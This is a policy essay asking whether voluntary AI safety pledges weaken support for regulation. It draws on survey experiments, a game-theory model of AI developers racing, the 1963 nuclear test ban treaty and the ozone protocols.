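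The experiments covered six environmental issues, including a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drink. The researchers described voluntary programmes by companies, varying at random how many firms had joined (breadth) and how much they had promised (depth). Participants then said whether they supported government regulation that would go further than the programme.

Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less likely to want strict regulation when nearly all firms took part, but typically not when only half did. The effect was strongest when the whole industry had joined.

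The officials and activists responded in the same direction as the voters, even though activists have stronger views and officials have more experience. This is important because ordinary voters know little about most regulatory questions, so one might expect a short description of a company programme to sway them easily.

The finding about breadth is awkward for people who promote pledges, because they usually regard full participation as a success. While half the industry is outside a pledge, everyone can see why a law might be necessary. That reason disappears once every firm has joined, even if the firms have promised very little. Nearly all the leading American laboratories take part in US testing of AI models, so it resembles the condition in which shallow programmes most reduced support for regulation.

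Broad participation is also hard for an industry to achieve. A company that wants to forestall a law has to persuade its competitors to join, and each would prefer to let the others bear the cost. Malhotra and colleagues therefore described their results as evidence of both a neglected source of corporate power and its limits.

The people in these experiments may have behaved reasonably. If every firm has promised to cut pollution somewhat, there is less pollution left for a law to deal with, and a strict law has costs. Someone who thinks the remaining benefit isn't worth those costs is reasoning as the campaigners do in the economic model. It would be more troubling if people lost interest in the law because they thought the programme achieved more than it did.

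### A carbon tax and a cheaper alternative

Experiments on climate policy come closer to distinguishing these explanations. In 2019 a team of behavioural scientists published six experiments comparing support for a carbon tax of $40 a ton with support for a "nudge", a policy that influences people's choices without forbidding or taxing anything. The nudge would sign households up for renewable electricity by default but let them opt out. It is a government policy, not a company pledge, but like a pledge it is cheap, popular and much weaker than the alternative.

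In the first experiment, the team asked 201 people to imagine that they were policymakers. Half could choose only between the carbon tax and doing nothing, and 70 percent of them chose the tax. The other half could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither, and 55 percent of them chose the tax, alone or with the nudge. Support for the tax was 15 percentage points lower in the second group even though its members could choose both policies.

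In a repeat with 800 people, the drop was smaller, about 8 points (from 72 to 63 percent), and could plausibly have been due to chance. When the description of the tax stressed that it would raise the price of heating and transport, support was much lower, at 46 percent without the nudge and 38 percent when it was available, a drop that could also have been due to chance.

Support for the carbon tax fell from 45 to 26 percent when participants were also offered a green energy nudge. It stayed at 44 percent when the nudge was on an unrelated subject, enrolling employees in a pension plan by default. People therefore seem to have treated the green energy nudge as dealing with the same problem as the tax, rather than simply disliking the adoption of two policies at once.

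People were also less likely to support the strong policy if they were asked about the weak one first. In an experiment with about 1,200 people, 61 percent supported the carbon tax when asked about it first, but only 43 percent did when they had already decided on the nudge. An equivalent pair of policies on retirement saving gave almost the same result, with support for a larger social security programme falling from 59 to 41 percent. Asking about the strong policy first did not reduce support for the nudge, which stayed at about 86 percent for energy.

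Policy expertise did not reduce the effect much. The team repeated the experiment with 641 alumni of a public policy school, more than half of whom had held jobs in which they influenced policy. Support for the carbon tax was 76 percent when the tax came first and 59 percent when the nudge came first. The drop also appeared among those with policymaking experience.

Participants generally rated the nudge as at least as effective as the tax, although the tax would reduce emissions far more. The last experiment, with 757 people, tested whether correcting this belief would affect support for the tax. Support for the tax was 70 percent when people considered it first and 60 percent when they considered the nudge first. But when the team explained that the nudge would have only a small effect, because most emissions come from other sources, support for the tax was 72 percent. Telling people that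 the government could use the tax revenue to lower other taxes brought support to 73 percent. Neither explanation noticeably reduced support for the nudge.

This suggests that a weak measure doesn't have to undermine a strong one if people know how weak it is. But the evidence comes from one experiment, in which the initial drop from 70 to 60 percent was only marginally significant. Misjudging the nudge also can't be the whole explanation, because even participants who knew that the tax was more effective became less willing to adopt it once the nudge was available. Some people seem to want an excuse not to pay for the expensive option, and the cheap one provides it.

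AI pledges often come with a general disclaimer that more is needed, such as METR's statement that company frameworks are no substitute for regulation. What worked in the experiment was more specific, because participants learned how little the nudge would achieve and where most of the problem lay. Campos's request that each company name measures that would be sufficient is closer to this. An equivalent for government testing might be a list of the risks that nobody is testing for.

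### When corporate action raises support for law

Voluntary action doesn't always reduce support for law. Dana and Nadler ran two studies of politically divisive practices, such as sustainable forestry and keeping hens out of cages. One hypothesis was that people might think companies were handling the problem and see no need for a law. The rival hypothesis was that news of companies' actions might make people notice the issue and conclude that it needed regulating. Their results suggest that a company's announcement can raise support for legislation, although the effect depends on a person's political orientation. They recommended that legislators consider using corporate endorsements when explaining a bill to the public.

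This result can be consistent with the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, despite the apparent contradiction, because the two teams asked about different kinds of law. Dana and Nadler asked whether the government should require the practice that companies had already adopted. Malhotra and colleagues asked about a law stricter than the voluntary programme. After some large buyers have gone cage-free, someone could easily be more willing to require it of every farm but less interested in going beyond that.

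If this is the explanation, voluntary action raises support for laws that codify it and lowers support for more ambitious ones. That would fit Karnofsky's recent view that law tends to follow practice. It would also mean that supporters and critics of AI pledges are each right about the laws they have in mind.

Other differences could also account for the results. Companies often announce changes such as cage-free eggs one at a time, which would make these announcements more like DuPont's than like an industry-wide programme. A single company's decision shows that a practice is affordable but leaves the rest of the industry unreformed. People may also have thought less about hens than about pollution before the study, so news about a company could do more to draw their attention to the issue. AI was obscure to most voters in 2023 but is familiar now, so an AI pledge would probably do less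 to draw attention to the problem today.

Researchers could separate these explanations fairly easily with an experiment. They would tell people about an AI testing pledge, randomly vary whether one company or all of them had signed, and ask how much people support two laws, one that makes the pledge compulsory and one that goes well beyond it. If the codification explanation is right, the pledge should raise support for the first law and lower support for the second, regardless of how many companies had signed.

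### From survey answers to legislation

A change in survey answers may have no effect on a law. In the first carbon tax experiment, support fell by 15 points but a majority still wanted the tax. In the larger experiment on the order of questions, support fell from 61 to 43 percent and was no longer a majority. We can therefore learn little from the size of a drop without knowing how close the vote was. Legislators also respond to party leaders, donors and the few voters who care intensely about an issue, who may not react as the average respondent does.

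The experiments measured opinions within minutes of people learning about a measure. In a real political argument, opponents of a pledge would quickly point out its weaknesses, roughly as the team did in the final carbon tax experiment when it told people how little the nudge would achieve. A survey that describes a pledge in a few sentences also can't capture what happens after the pledge is made. Companies may break it or an accident may discredit it, and people who were reassured at first might then be angrier than if nobody had promised anything.

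Survey experiments are well suited to finding the harm that critics fear from pledges, but they would miss most of the benefits that supporters expect. People can lose interest in legislation as soon as they hear about a pledge, while benefits such as working tests and trained staff take years to develop inside companies and agencies. Even if every survey showed that pledges reduce support for law, their total effect on legislation could still be positive.

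Dana and Nadler say that most research on self-regulation has looked at companies rather than the public. Some of it suggests further ways voluntary action can lead to stricter rules. Regulators, who can choose how strictly to enforce a law, may demand more of a company that has shown it can do more. Companies that have given in to activists once may also be more receptive to them in future. Asking people whether they support a bill would not detect either effect.

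### AI commitments with penalties

Preventing a law does little harm if the voluntary commitment works as well as the law would have. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) used a mathematical model of a race between AI developers to argue that voluntary commitments could work better than a law, in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*.

In the model, two developers compete for a large prize, such as dominance of a market. At each step, a developer either takes safety precautions, which cost money and take time, or skips them and moves faster, by a factor of one and a half in the main calculations. Whoever finishes first takes the prize, and developers who tie share it. But a developer that won by skipping precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything it gained.

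On the paper's figures, the race is dangerous because each developer is tempted to be reckless, even though both would do better if both were careful. The prize is 10,000 and the race takes 100 steps at normal speed, so the prize is worth 100 per step. (The running costs and income are smaller and hardly matter.) Two careful developers get 50 each per step. Two reckless ones finish sooner and would get 75 each, but if the chance of disaster is 50 percent, they can expect only 37.5. If only one is reckless, it takes the entire prize at the faster pace, which is worth 150 per step, or 75 after allowing for disaster, and the careful one gets almost nothing.

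At this speed, the conflict exists when the chance of disaster is between about 33 and 78 percent. Above that range, developers learn to be careful without any rules. Below it, the two developers do better overall by being reckless, which counts as desirable innovation in the model. A regulator who punished all unsafe behaviour would help within the range but suppress innovation below it. Regulators can't easily avoid this mistake, because nobody knows the true risk of a new technology early on.

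Han and colleagues therefore let each developer choose whether to offer a safety commitment before the race. The commitment takes effect only if both agree. A developer that commits and then cheats is slowed down as a penalty, imposed either by an outside institution or by the other developer, which also slows itself somewhat by doing so. Developers that never commit face no penalty. The team then calculated which strategies would spread in a population of 100 developers who tend to copy whoever is doing well.

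By the model's standards, the option to commit gave good results at every level of risk. When risk was low, developers who openly refused to commit and innovated freely did best. At intermediate risk, the most successful developers committed, kept their word and punished those who broke theirs. When risk was high, developers were careful even without committing. If penalties set back those who imposed them and were not very effective, some developers made commitments and broke them.

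Refusing to commit brings no advantage at intermediate risk, even though refusers are never punished, because committed developers take precautions only with partners who have also committed. Against anyone else they skip precautions too, so a refuser gains no head start. Real safety pledges sometimes contain a similar condition, such as METR's suggested exception for a company whose rivals are more dangerous. This condition deters others from staying out in the model, but in practice it also means that one determined outsider can lead everyone to drop their precautions.

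Commitments in the model are voluntary to make but binding once made, and Han and colleagues suggested enforcing them with legal contracts. Current AI testing agreements carry no contractual penalty. A company that withdraws risks its reputation, which Han and colleagues mention as one possible sanction, but Google and Anthropic have both dropped safety promises and continued to compete. The model therefore supports enforceable agreements between companies more than it supports existing pledges. It also has no legislature, so it can't show whether making commitments would reduce the chance of a law.

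The model's standard for a good outcome is also narrow. A disaster wipes out the reckless developer's winnings and harms nobody else. With a 30 percent chance of disaster, two reckless developers can expect 52.5 each per step, compared with 50 for two careful ones, so recklessness counts as better for the group. Few people outside the companies would accept a 30 percent chance of an AI disaster on those terms. If the calculation included harm to the public, the range in which strict rules are a mistake would shrink, perhaps to almost nothing.

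Later work changed which developers in the model compete with each other. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, a 2022 summary of this research, reports that the conflict between individual and collective interests is much weaker when some developers have far more connections and influence than others, which reduces the need for regulation. This may not apply to frontier AI, where a few companies all compete directly with one another.

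Han and colleagues also compared AI with vaccines. A company that cuts corners on a vaccine can't profit from it until the authorities are satisfied that it is safe, whereas an AI developer can usually release its product and start earning at once. A law requiring approval before release would change the race, because finishing first would be worth little to a developer that couldn't show its model was safe.

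## The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963

Survey experiments record what people think minutes after hearing about a weak measure, while nuclear arms control provides a record of more than sixty years. On August 5, 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater, but not underground. They had spent five years trying to ban all tests, and most people have judged the treaty against that larger goal. Some campaigners wanted to go further and end the nuclear arms race.

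### Why governments wanted to ban every test

The three countries carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958 (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). The American "Bravo" test of 1954 was as powerful as 1,000 Hiroshima bombs, and its fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. People also worried about radioactive strontium in food, especially milk. A US government study tentatively concluded in 2001 that fallout from 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 American deaths.

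Moving the tests underground would prevent most of the fallout. Governments wanted a full ban because a country that can't test will struggle to develop a first bomb or improve the ones it has. President Kennedy said in March 1963 that he feared a world in the 1970s with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers, and he was particularly worried about China. American officials also expected a ban to preserve their country's lead. In 1958 a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe estimated that the United States should be ahead in nearly all weight classes of weapon by the end of that year.

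### The dispute over inspections

A test in the atmosphere spreads debris that other countries can detect, but an underground test can be hard to distinguish from a small earthquake. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons, a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The three powers stopped testing that autumn and began to negotiate.

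When instruments could not tell an explosion from an earthquake, the Americans wanted to send a team to the site. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, suspected the teams would be spies, and later wrote that they would have discovered how weak his country was. Soviet negotiators first demanded a veto over inspections. In 1959 Khrushchev suggested a fixed number of visits instead, and the two sides then argued about the number. The figures below come from Burr and Montford and from a chronology in Time.

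| Date | Inspections a year the US wanted | Inspections a year the Soviet Union would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 20 | None |
| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |

The figure of 20 came from a plan to inspect a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 tremors a year. Suppose the Soviet Union hid five tests among those 100 and inspectors chose sites at random. They would have about a 68 percent chance of visiting at least one test site with 20 inspections, 31 percent with seven, and 14 percent with three. Real inspectors would do better, because intelligence reports would help them choose. Some American officials argued that even a modest chance of being caught would deter cheating.

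The American estimate of the number of tremors was wrong because the Air Force office responsible for it had greatly overestimated how often small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union. In January 1959 the United States announced that new data showed many more earthquakes resembling explosions than the Geneva scientists had assumed. Soviet negotiators challenged the figures, but because of secrecy, the Americans didn't find the mistake for several years. If there were really 50 unidentified tremors a year, inspecting a fifth of them would have taken only 10 visits.

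A misunderstanding then made things worse, according to *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63* by James Goodby, who worked on the talks for the agency. Khrushchev believed an American negotiator had privately said three inspections would be enough, so he offered two or three in December 1962, at some risk to his standing at home. Kennedy thought the Senate would never accept so few after the United States had asked for 20. At talks in New York in January 1963, the Americans and British tried to discuss how inspections would work, hoping that better inspections would let them accept fewer, but the Soviet delegation would discuss only the number. Khrushchev felt the West had rejected an offer made in good faith.

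Kennedy was willing to consider six inspections, or even five, if the two sides could agree on how to conduct them. They never did.

### A ban that needed no inspectors

Some early advocates of a partial ban wanted to keep testing. In January 1959 John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which developed American nuclear weapons, urged the government to ban only atmospheric tests until it could resolve the verification problem. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles replied that the proposal was politically impossible, because the Soviet Union could blame the United States for ending the talks on a full ban. President Eisenhower offered Khrushchev a version of McCone's proposal that April, but Khrushchev rejected it and called for a full ban.

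In August 1962 the United States and Britain presented two draft treaties, one comprehensive and one limited. They said they preferred the comprehensive treaty but would accept the limited one as a first step. According to Goodby, the British thought the limited treaty could succeed only if the public and the Soviet Union saw a comprehensive ban as a feasible goal. The Soviet Union rejected both drafts immediately.

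Khrushchev changed his mind the following summer, after the Cuban missile crisis had brought the two countries close to war and while his relations with China were collapsing. On July 2, 1963, he said he would accept a ban on tests everywhere except underground. This removed the need for the inspections that had worried the Kremlin, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. The limited draft had been ready for almost a year, and negotiators in Moscow finished within two weeks.

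People who hoped the treaty would lead to a full ban supported it, and so did officials who wanted to avoid one. Support for the treaty is therefore weak evidence of its likely effects.

### Less fallout and more tests

The table adds up the yearly counts for the three original parties in *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006*, by Fedchenko and Ferm Hellgren of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The totals include the two bombs dropped on Japan.

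| Country | Atmospheric or underwater, to the end of 1963 | Underground, to the end of 1963 | Underground, from 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 217 | 132 | 683 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 2 | 494 |
| Britain | 21 | 2 | 22 |
| Total | 457 | 136 | 1,199 |

The three countries never tested in the atmosphere again, so the treaty largely succeeded in reducing fallout. France and China refused to sign and together carried out 69 more atmospheric tests, the last in 1980. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) show that some underground tests also leaked radioactive gas and particles that crossed borders. Even so, far less radioactive material entered the air than if the two largest testers had continued as before.

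The treaty did much less to slow the arms race. The three countries carried out 593 nuclear explosions by the end of 1963, or about 31 a year, and another 1,199 between then and their last test in 1992, or about 41 a year. These averages exaggerate the increase, since the three carried out 177 tests in 1962 alone and no more than 73 in any year after the treaty.

The journalist I. F. Stone made the best-known case against the treaty in The New York Review of Books in May 1970. He reported official figures of 98 American tests before the treaty and 210 in the seven years since. Those figures omitted many tests, and later counts list 349 American explosions through 1963 and 275 in the next six years. Stone was right that testing had continued at a high rate, but the total had not more than doubled.

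The United States was already testing underground before the treaty. It carried out 57 underground tests in 1962 and 45 in 1964. The Soviet Union had tested underground only twice before the treaty, so its practice changed much more.

The weapons that the tests made possible matter more than the number of tests. In 1971 Carl Walske, the US defense secretary's assistant for atomic energy, said the tests since 1963 had made the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles possible in their existing form, and that without those tests the country might have had systems only a fraction as effective. Walske had reason to defend the testing programme, but critics of the treaty agreed with him about what the tests had achieved. Each Minuteman III could carry three warheads and each Poseidon ten, aimed at separate targets, so the two superpowers' arsenals could grow rapidly without more missiles.

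The treaty may have done more to slow the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thought it helped by making tests much more expensive. Four countries had tested a weapon when Kennedy gave his warning, and only China and India had joined them by the end of the 1970s. Other treaties and American alliances also discouraged countries from developing nuclear weapons, so the slow spread wasn't due to the 1963 treaty alone.

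### The assurances given to the generals

Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to ratify the treaty. He would probably have lost if the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had testified against it. In July 1963 each of them had held that a limited ban was not in the national interest.

The following month the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed to support the treaty on four conditions, set out in their *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12*. The government had to run a "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" programme of underground tests, maintain modern weapons laboratories, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and improve its ability to detect Soviet violations. They worried most that "euphoria" in the West would weaken public support for defence.

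Kennedy promised Senate leaders in writing on September 10 that the government would meet these conditions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2009). His promise was key to winning over Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. During the hearings, General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force said the treaty would probably increase the military budget. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara argued that it would prolong America's technological lead, because underground tests were harder and Americans had more experience with them.

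Stone thought these assurances mattered more than the treaty itself. They probably made it harder for a later president to stop testing, since stopping would have broken a promise that senators had relied on. In the treaty's preamble, the three governments had also promised to keep negotiating towards an end to all tests, but that promise had no deadline and no funded agency to carry it out, while the testing programme had money and a large staff.

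The assurances did not bind the government permanently. In 1976 President Ford weakened the promise to stay ready for atmospheric tests, and in 1993 Congress banned spending to keep it. Later presidents used similar assurances to win military support for stricter treaties. Without the original assurances, the Senate might well have rejected the limited ban, and both sides could have gone on testing in the atmosphere.

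### What happened to the campaign

Kennedy's science adviser credited campaigners, more than the government's own arms control officials, with persuading the president to support the treaty. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Power of Women Strike for Peace*, he singled out Women Strike for Peace, the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy and the chemist Linus Pauling.

Stone argued that the campaign then lost its audience because it had succeeded. Once the fallout declined, it no longer had the issue that had won it mass support. It had been easy to persuade parents to worry about radioactive milk, but it was much harder to keep them worried about a war that might never come.

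Historians have found a similar decline, though with more than one cause. In Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*, Lawrence Wittner writes that resistance to nuclear weapons fell dramatically from the mid-1960s to the mid-1970s. By his account, many activists were exhausted, and the treaty, along with better relations with the Soviet Union, had convinced many people that the nuclear crisis was over. Paul Boyer, who wrote a history of the decline, *From Activism to Apathy* (1984), later told Studio C Chicago that the treaties gave millions of Americans the sense that the issue was "under control". He added that the Vietnam War and Watergate drew attention away from it.

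The decline was not immediate. About 200,000 people joined antinuclear marches around the world in the spring of 1962, and half a million did in 1964, after the treaty had taken effect, so it is difficult to blame the treaty alone. But the war in Vietnam can't explain why so many people thought governments had the nuclear problem under control when those governments were building more weapons. The decline is the closest precedent for the pause campaigners' fear that a partial AI measure will reduce support for a stronger one.

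### The treaties that followed

The next major agreement was the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. St. Louis Public Radio (2013) credits the test ban with helping to make it possible, and its preamble cites the 1963 promise to seek an end to all tests. But Secretary of State Dean Rusk was already pursuing an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons in early 1963, while the test ban was still being negotiated, and his interest led to the 1968 treaty. The test ban therefore did not give the superpowers the idea, though it may have helped by showing that they could reach an agreement.

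In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty ruled out the largest tests but allowed most weapons development to continue. The United States later insisted on stricter verification, and the Senate approved the treaty only in 1990, by 98 votes to none.

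Meanwhile, scientists were removing the technical reason for leaving underground tests out of the 1963 treaty. In 1976 an international group of experts began researching how to monitor a full ban. In the 1980s seismologists including Lynn Sykes and Jack Evernden argued that on-site inspections were no longer necessary. By 2003, according to Burr and Montford, monitors had a high probability of detecting any test above one kiloton, whereas the Geneva scientists had set a threshold of five kilotons for underground tests in 1958.

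The 1963 treaty also gave supporters of a full ban a legal way to pursue one. A third of its parties could call a conference to amend it, and in 1991 the parties met to consider extending the ban to underground tests. The conference kept the issue in front of governments, but the three original parties, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, could each veto any amendment, including one that strengthened their own commitments. American opposition blocked the extension.

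The end of the Cold War did more to change their position. The Soviet Union stopped testing in early 1991, and in 1992 Congress imposed a nine-month halt on American tests, which successive presidents extended. Formal negotiations on a worldwide ban started in 1994, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature on September 24, 1996, 33 years after the partial treaty. The earlier treaty had kept a full ban on the agenda and given it some legal support, but there is much less evidence that it made a full ban come sooner.

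### The full ban in 2026

The comprehensive treaty is still not in force because it needs ratification by 44 named countries and nine are missing, according to Lederer's *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel signed but never ratified it. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified it in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the status of the United States, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026). The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. The treaty has been ratified by 179 countries, most recently Tonga in July 2026.

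Governments have nevertheless mostly behaved as though the treaty were in force. They carried out more than 2,000 tests in the half-century before it and fewer than a dozen in the three decades since. North Korea conducted the last known test in September 2017. In January 2026, the pause since that test became the longest period without a nuclear explosion since 1945 (Lendon 2026, *Good news*).

That restraint is now less secure. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered preparations to test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with Russia and China, which he accused of testing secretly. Both countries deny this. A week later President Putin told the Russian military to begin preparing for tests. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned in August 2026 that any new test could lead other countries to test and set off an arms race. In November Robert Floyd, who heads the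 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, said resumed testing could have a "domino effect", according to Sputnik's *《全面禁止核试验条约》组织：恢复核试验可能引发“多米诺骨牌效应”* (2026).

If the United States resumed testing, the treaties it has ratified would still allow underground tests of up to 150 kilotons. The partial regime has therefore remained binding law for more than sixty years, although in practice a nearly complete ban replaced it in the 1990s.

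### Whether a full ban was possible in 1963

The case that the treaty entrenched weak rules depends partly on whether its supporters could have won a stronger one. Those who think so can point out that the two sides were only four inspections apart in February 1963, and that Kennedy would have considered closing half of that gap. The American demand for on-site inspections also rested partly on faulty earthquake data, and an article in The Harvard Crimson that March argued that better seismology had made the demand appear unwarranted. Science for Peace, a Canadian group, blames factions in both countries for resisting compromise, and says that a chance to prevent multiple-warhead missiles may have been lost.

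Stone went further, arguing that Khrushchev was ready for wider disarmament talks and that Kennedy wanted only a narrow bargain. Khrushchev did ask for cuts in military budgets and a non-aggression pact between the two alliances, which suggests he was interested in other agreements. But he had not accepted the inspections that a full test ban would have required.

The officials involved were more pessimistic. Goodby thought Llewellyn Thompson, the State Department's chief adviser on Soviet affairs, had good reason to doubt that the Soviet Union would agree to a full ban. By July, everyone at the meeting to prepare the American negotiators considered the limited treaty the only realistic outcome. The small numerical gap is also misleading, because the two sides had not agreed on how an inspection would work.

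Even if Khrushchev had accepted seven inspections, Kennedy would have needed the Senate's approval. The Joint Chiefs had said in April that they opposed any treaty that did not let the United States test below a detection threshold. The limited treaty passed with their support, but it would have failed if 15 of the 80 senators who voted for it had changed sides. A full ban probably could not have been achieved that year, because it would have ended the underground tests that won the chiefs' support, and they would have opposed it.

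A full ban a few years later is harder to rule out. Seismology was improving, and continued atmospheric testing would have kept fallout in the news and sustained the campaign against testing. If the partial treaty did prevent an earlier full ban, this is the most plausible way it happened. But waiting for a full ban would have meant several more years of fallout, exposing more people to radiation, and the war in Vietnam might have ended negotiations anyway.

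## The ozone treaties and the climate treaties

There was only one test ban, so nobody can check what a different first treaty would have achieved. The ozone and climate treaties allow a rough comparison because governments started both the same way. They first adopted a framework convention, a general treaty in which countries agree to study a problem and keep meeting but accept no binding cuts. They negotiated specific limits in later treaties called protocols.

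The larger goal for ozone was to stop using the chemicals that destroy it. Countries have now phased out 99.5 percent of them, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The climate goal since 2015 has been to keep warming well below 2°C, and preferably to 1.5°C. Current pledges would allow about 2.6°C of warming.

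### A convention without cuts

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could rise into the stratosphere and break down ozone, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light. With less ozone, more people would get skin cancer.

Thirty-six countries took part in the conference that adopted the Vienna Convention on March 22, 1985. The treaty, reprinted in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1990), commits countries to take "appropriate measures" to protect the ozone layer but does not specify which chemicals to cut or by how much. Countries must limit an activity only if it is found to be harmful or likely to be harmful. The treaty's more detailed requirements cover research and data sharing.

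A working group had tried to write a protocol on CFCs in time for the Vienna conference but could not finish it. The delegates therefore passed a resolution to restart the work. They authorised another conference to adopt a protocol, "if possible in 1987", and urged countries to control their CFC emissions in the meantime (UN Environment Programme, *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer Final Act*, 1985).

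The Vienna Convention took effect in September 1988, a year after governments adopted the protocol, so its formal procedures can't have produced the first binding cuts. The resolution is a more likely cause, since it set up a working group and gave it a target date. The 1963 test ban promised further talks but set no date for them.

### From half to zero in five years

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on September 16, 1987. It covered five CFCs and three halons, which are fire-fighting chemicals. The original text, in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), required developed countries to hold their CFC consumption at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80 percent of that level from mid-1993 and 50 percent from mid-1998. They only had to freeze their halon consumption. The limits applied to a weighted total,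 in which a tonne of a less destructive CFC counted for less, so each country could choose which CFCs to cut first.

The cut to 50 percent would happen automatically unless two-thirds of the parties, representing two-thirds of consumption, voted to cancel it. Countries that wanted a weaker treaty would have had to win that vote. The preamble also named the eventual elimination of these chemicals as the objective, although the schedule stopped at 50 percent.

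In London in June 1990, the parties agreed to phase out CFCs completely. The Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) sets out the new schedule, which reduced CFCs to 50 percent from 1995, 15 percent from 1997 and zero from 2000. It also committed the parties to meet again in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating the reduction schedule". In Copenhagen in November 1992, they agreed to cut CFCs by 75 percent by January 1994 and end them by January 1996, according to a British minister's statement to Parliament (Hansard, 1992).

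The table shows how much a developed country could consume under each version, as a percentage of its 1986 level.

| Year | 1987 schedule | 1990 schedule | 1992 schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 80 | 100 | 25 |
| 1995 | 80 | 50 | 25 |
| 1996 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| 1997 | 80 | 15 | 0 |
| 1999 | 50 | 15 | 0 |
| 2000 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The 1990 schedule was briefly looser than the original because it dropped the 20 percent cut due in 1993, but it was much stricter over the whole period. Leaving aside exemptions for essential uses, a country that consumed 100 tonnes in 1986 could have consumed a total of 485 tonnes from 1994 through 2000 under the original schedule, 245 under the 1990 schedule and 50 under the third.

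National policy sometimes came before the treaty. The new 1996 date matched a commitment President George H. W. Bush had already made for the United States in February 1992, according to the EPA's *Accelerated Phaseout of Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*.

The parties also added chemicals to the treaty. In London they included carbon tetrachloride and the solvent methyl chloroform. In Copenhagen they set the first limits on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which damage ozone less than CFCs and which many manufacturers were adopting as replacements. Developed countries had to cap HCFCs from 1996 and phase them out by 2030.

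Manufacturers then turned to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. By 2016 HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15 percent a year, mainly because of the earlier phase-outs, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). In October 2016, after seven years of negotiations, the parties agreed in Kigali to phase down HFCs. Most developed countries had to cut them by 10 percent by 2019 and 40 percent by 2024, and must cut them by 85 percent by 2036. Most developing countries must cut them by 80 percent by 2045, while ten countries with very hot climates have until 2047 to cut them by 85 percent.

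By November 2026, 176 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. Almost all parties have met their first targets. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023.

### How the parties could tighten the rules

The Montreal Protocol required the parties to reassess its limits in 1990 and at least every four years afterwards. Before each review, they had to appoint panels of experts on the science, environmental effects, available technology and costs. The reviews meant that the parties regularly considered tighter limits, and the panels gave delegates an agreed account of which replacements for the controlled chemicals were ready.

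The parties could then change the limits in two ways. They could "adjust" the cuts for a chemical already in the treaty, and the new limits would bind every party six months after formal notice, without national ratification. Adding a new chemical required an amendment, which bound only the countries that ratified it. The adjustments agreed in London took effect in March 1991, but the amendment agreed at the same meeting did not take effect until August 1992. Only 65 parties had ratified it by July 1993, according to a United Nations handbook.

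A two-thirds majority representing at least half of consumption can adjust the cuts over the objections of the rest, but the parties have always reached consensus. The Ozone Secretariat reported that in July 2026, when two countries wanted the same committee seat, a speaker warned that a vote would be the first failure of consensus in the protocol's history. The risk of being outvoted may have encouraged reluctant governments to compromise, but there is a stronger case that adjustments were faster because they did not need ratification.

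The Montreal Protocol used trade rules to deal with countries that stayed out, a problem that critics of AI pledges also raise about developers who refuse to sign. Within a year of the protocol taking effect, parties had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties. From 1993, a party's CFC exports to non-parties counted against its own consumption limit. The parties also had to draw up a list of products containing CFCs and ban imports of those products from non-parties. A non-party could avoid the import bans by showing that it met the protocol's limits. As more countries joined, CFC producers outside the treaty lost more of their customers.

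The Montreal Protocol let developing countries delay each cut by ten years, as long as their annual use of the controlled chemicals stayed below 0.3 kilograms per person. A country of 100 million people could therefore use up to 30,000 tonnes a year. This gave developing countries a reason to join, but it also allowed some of them to expand their use considerably.

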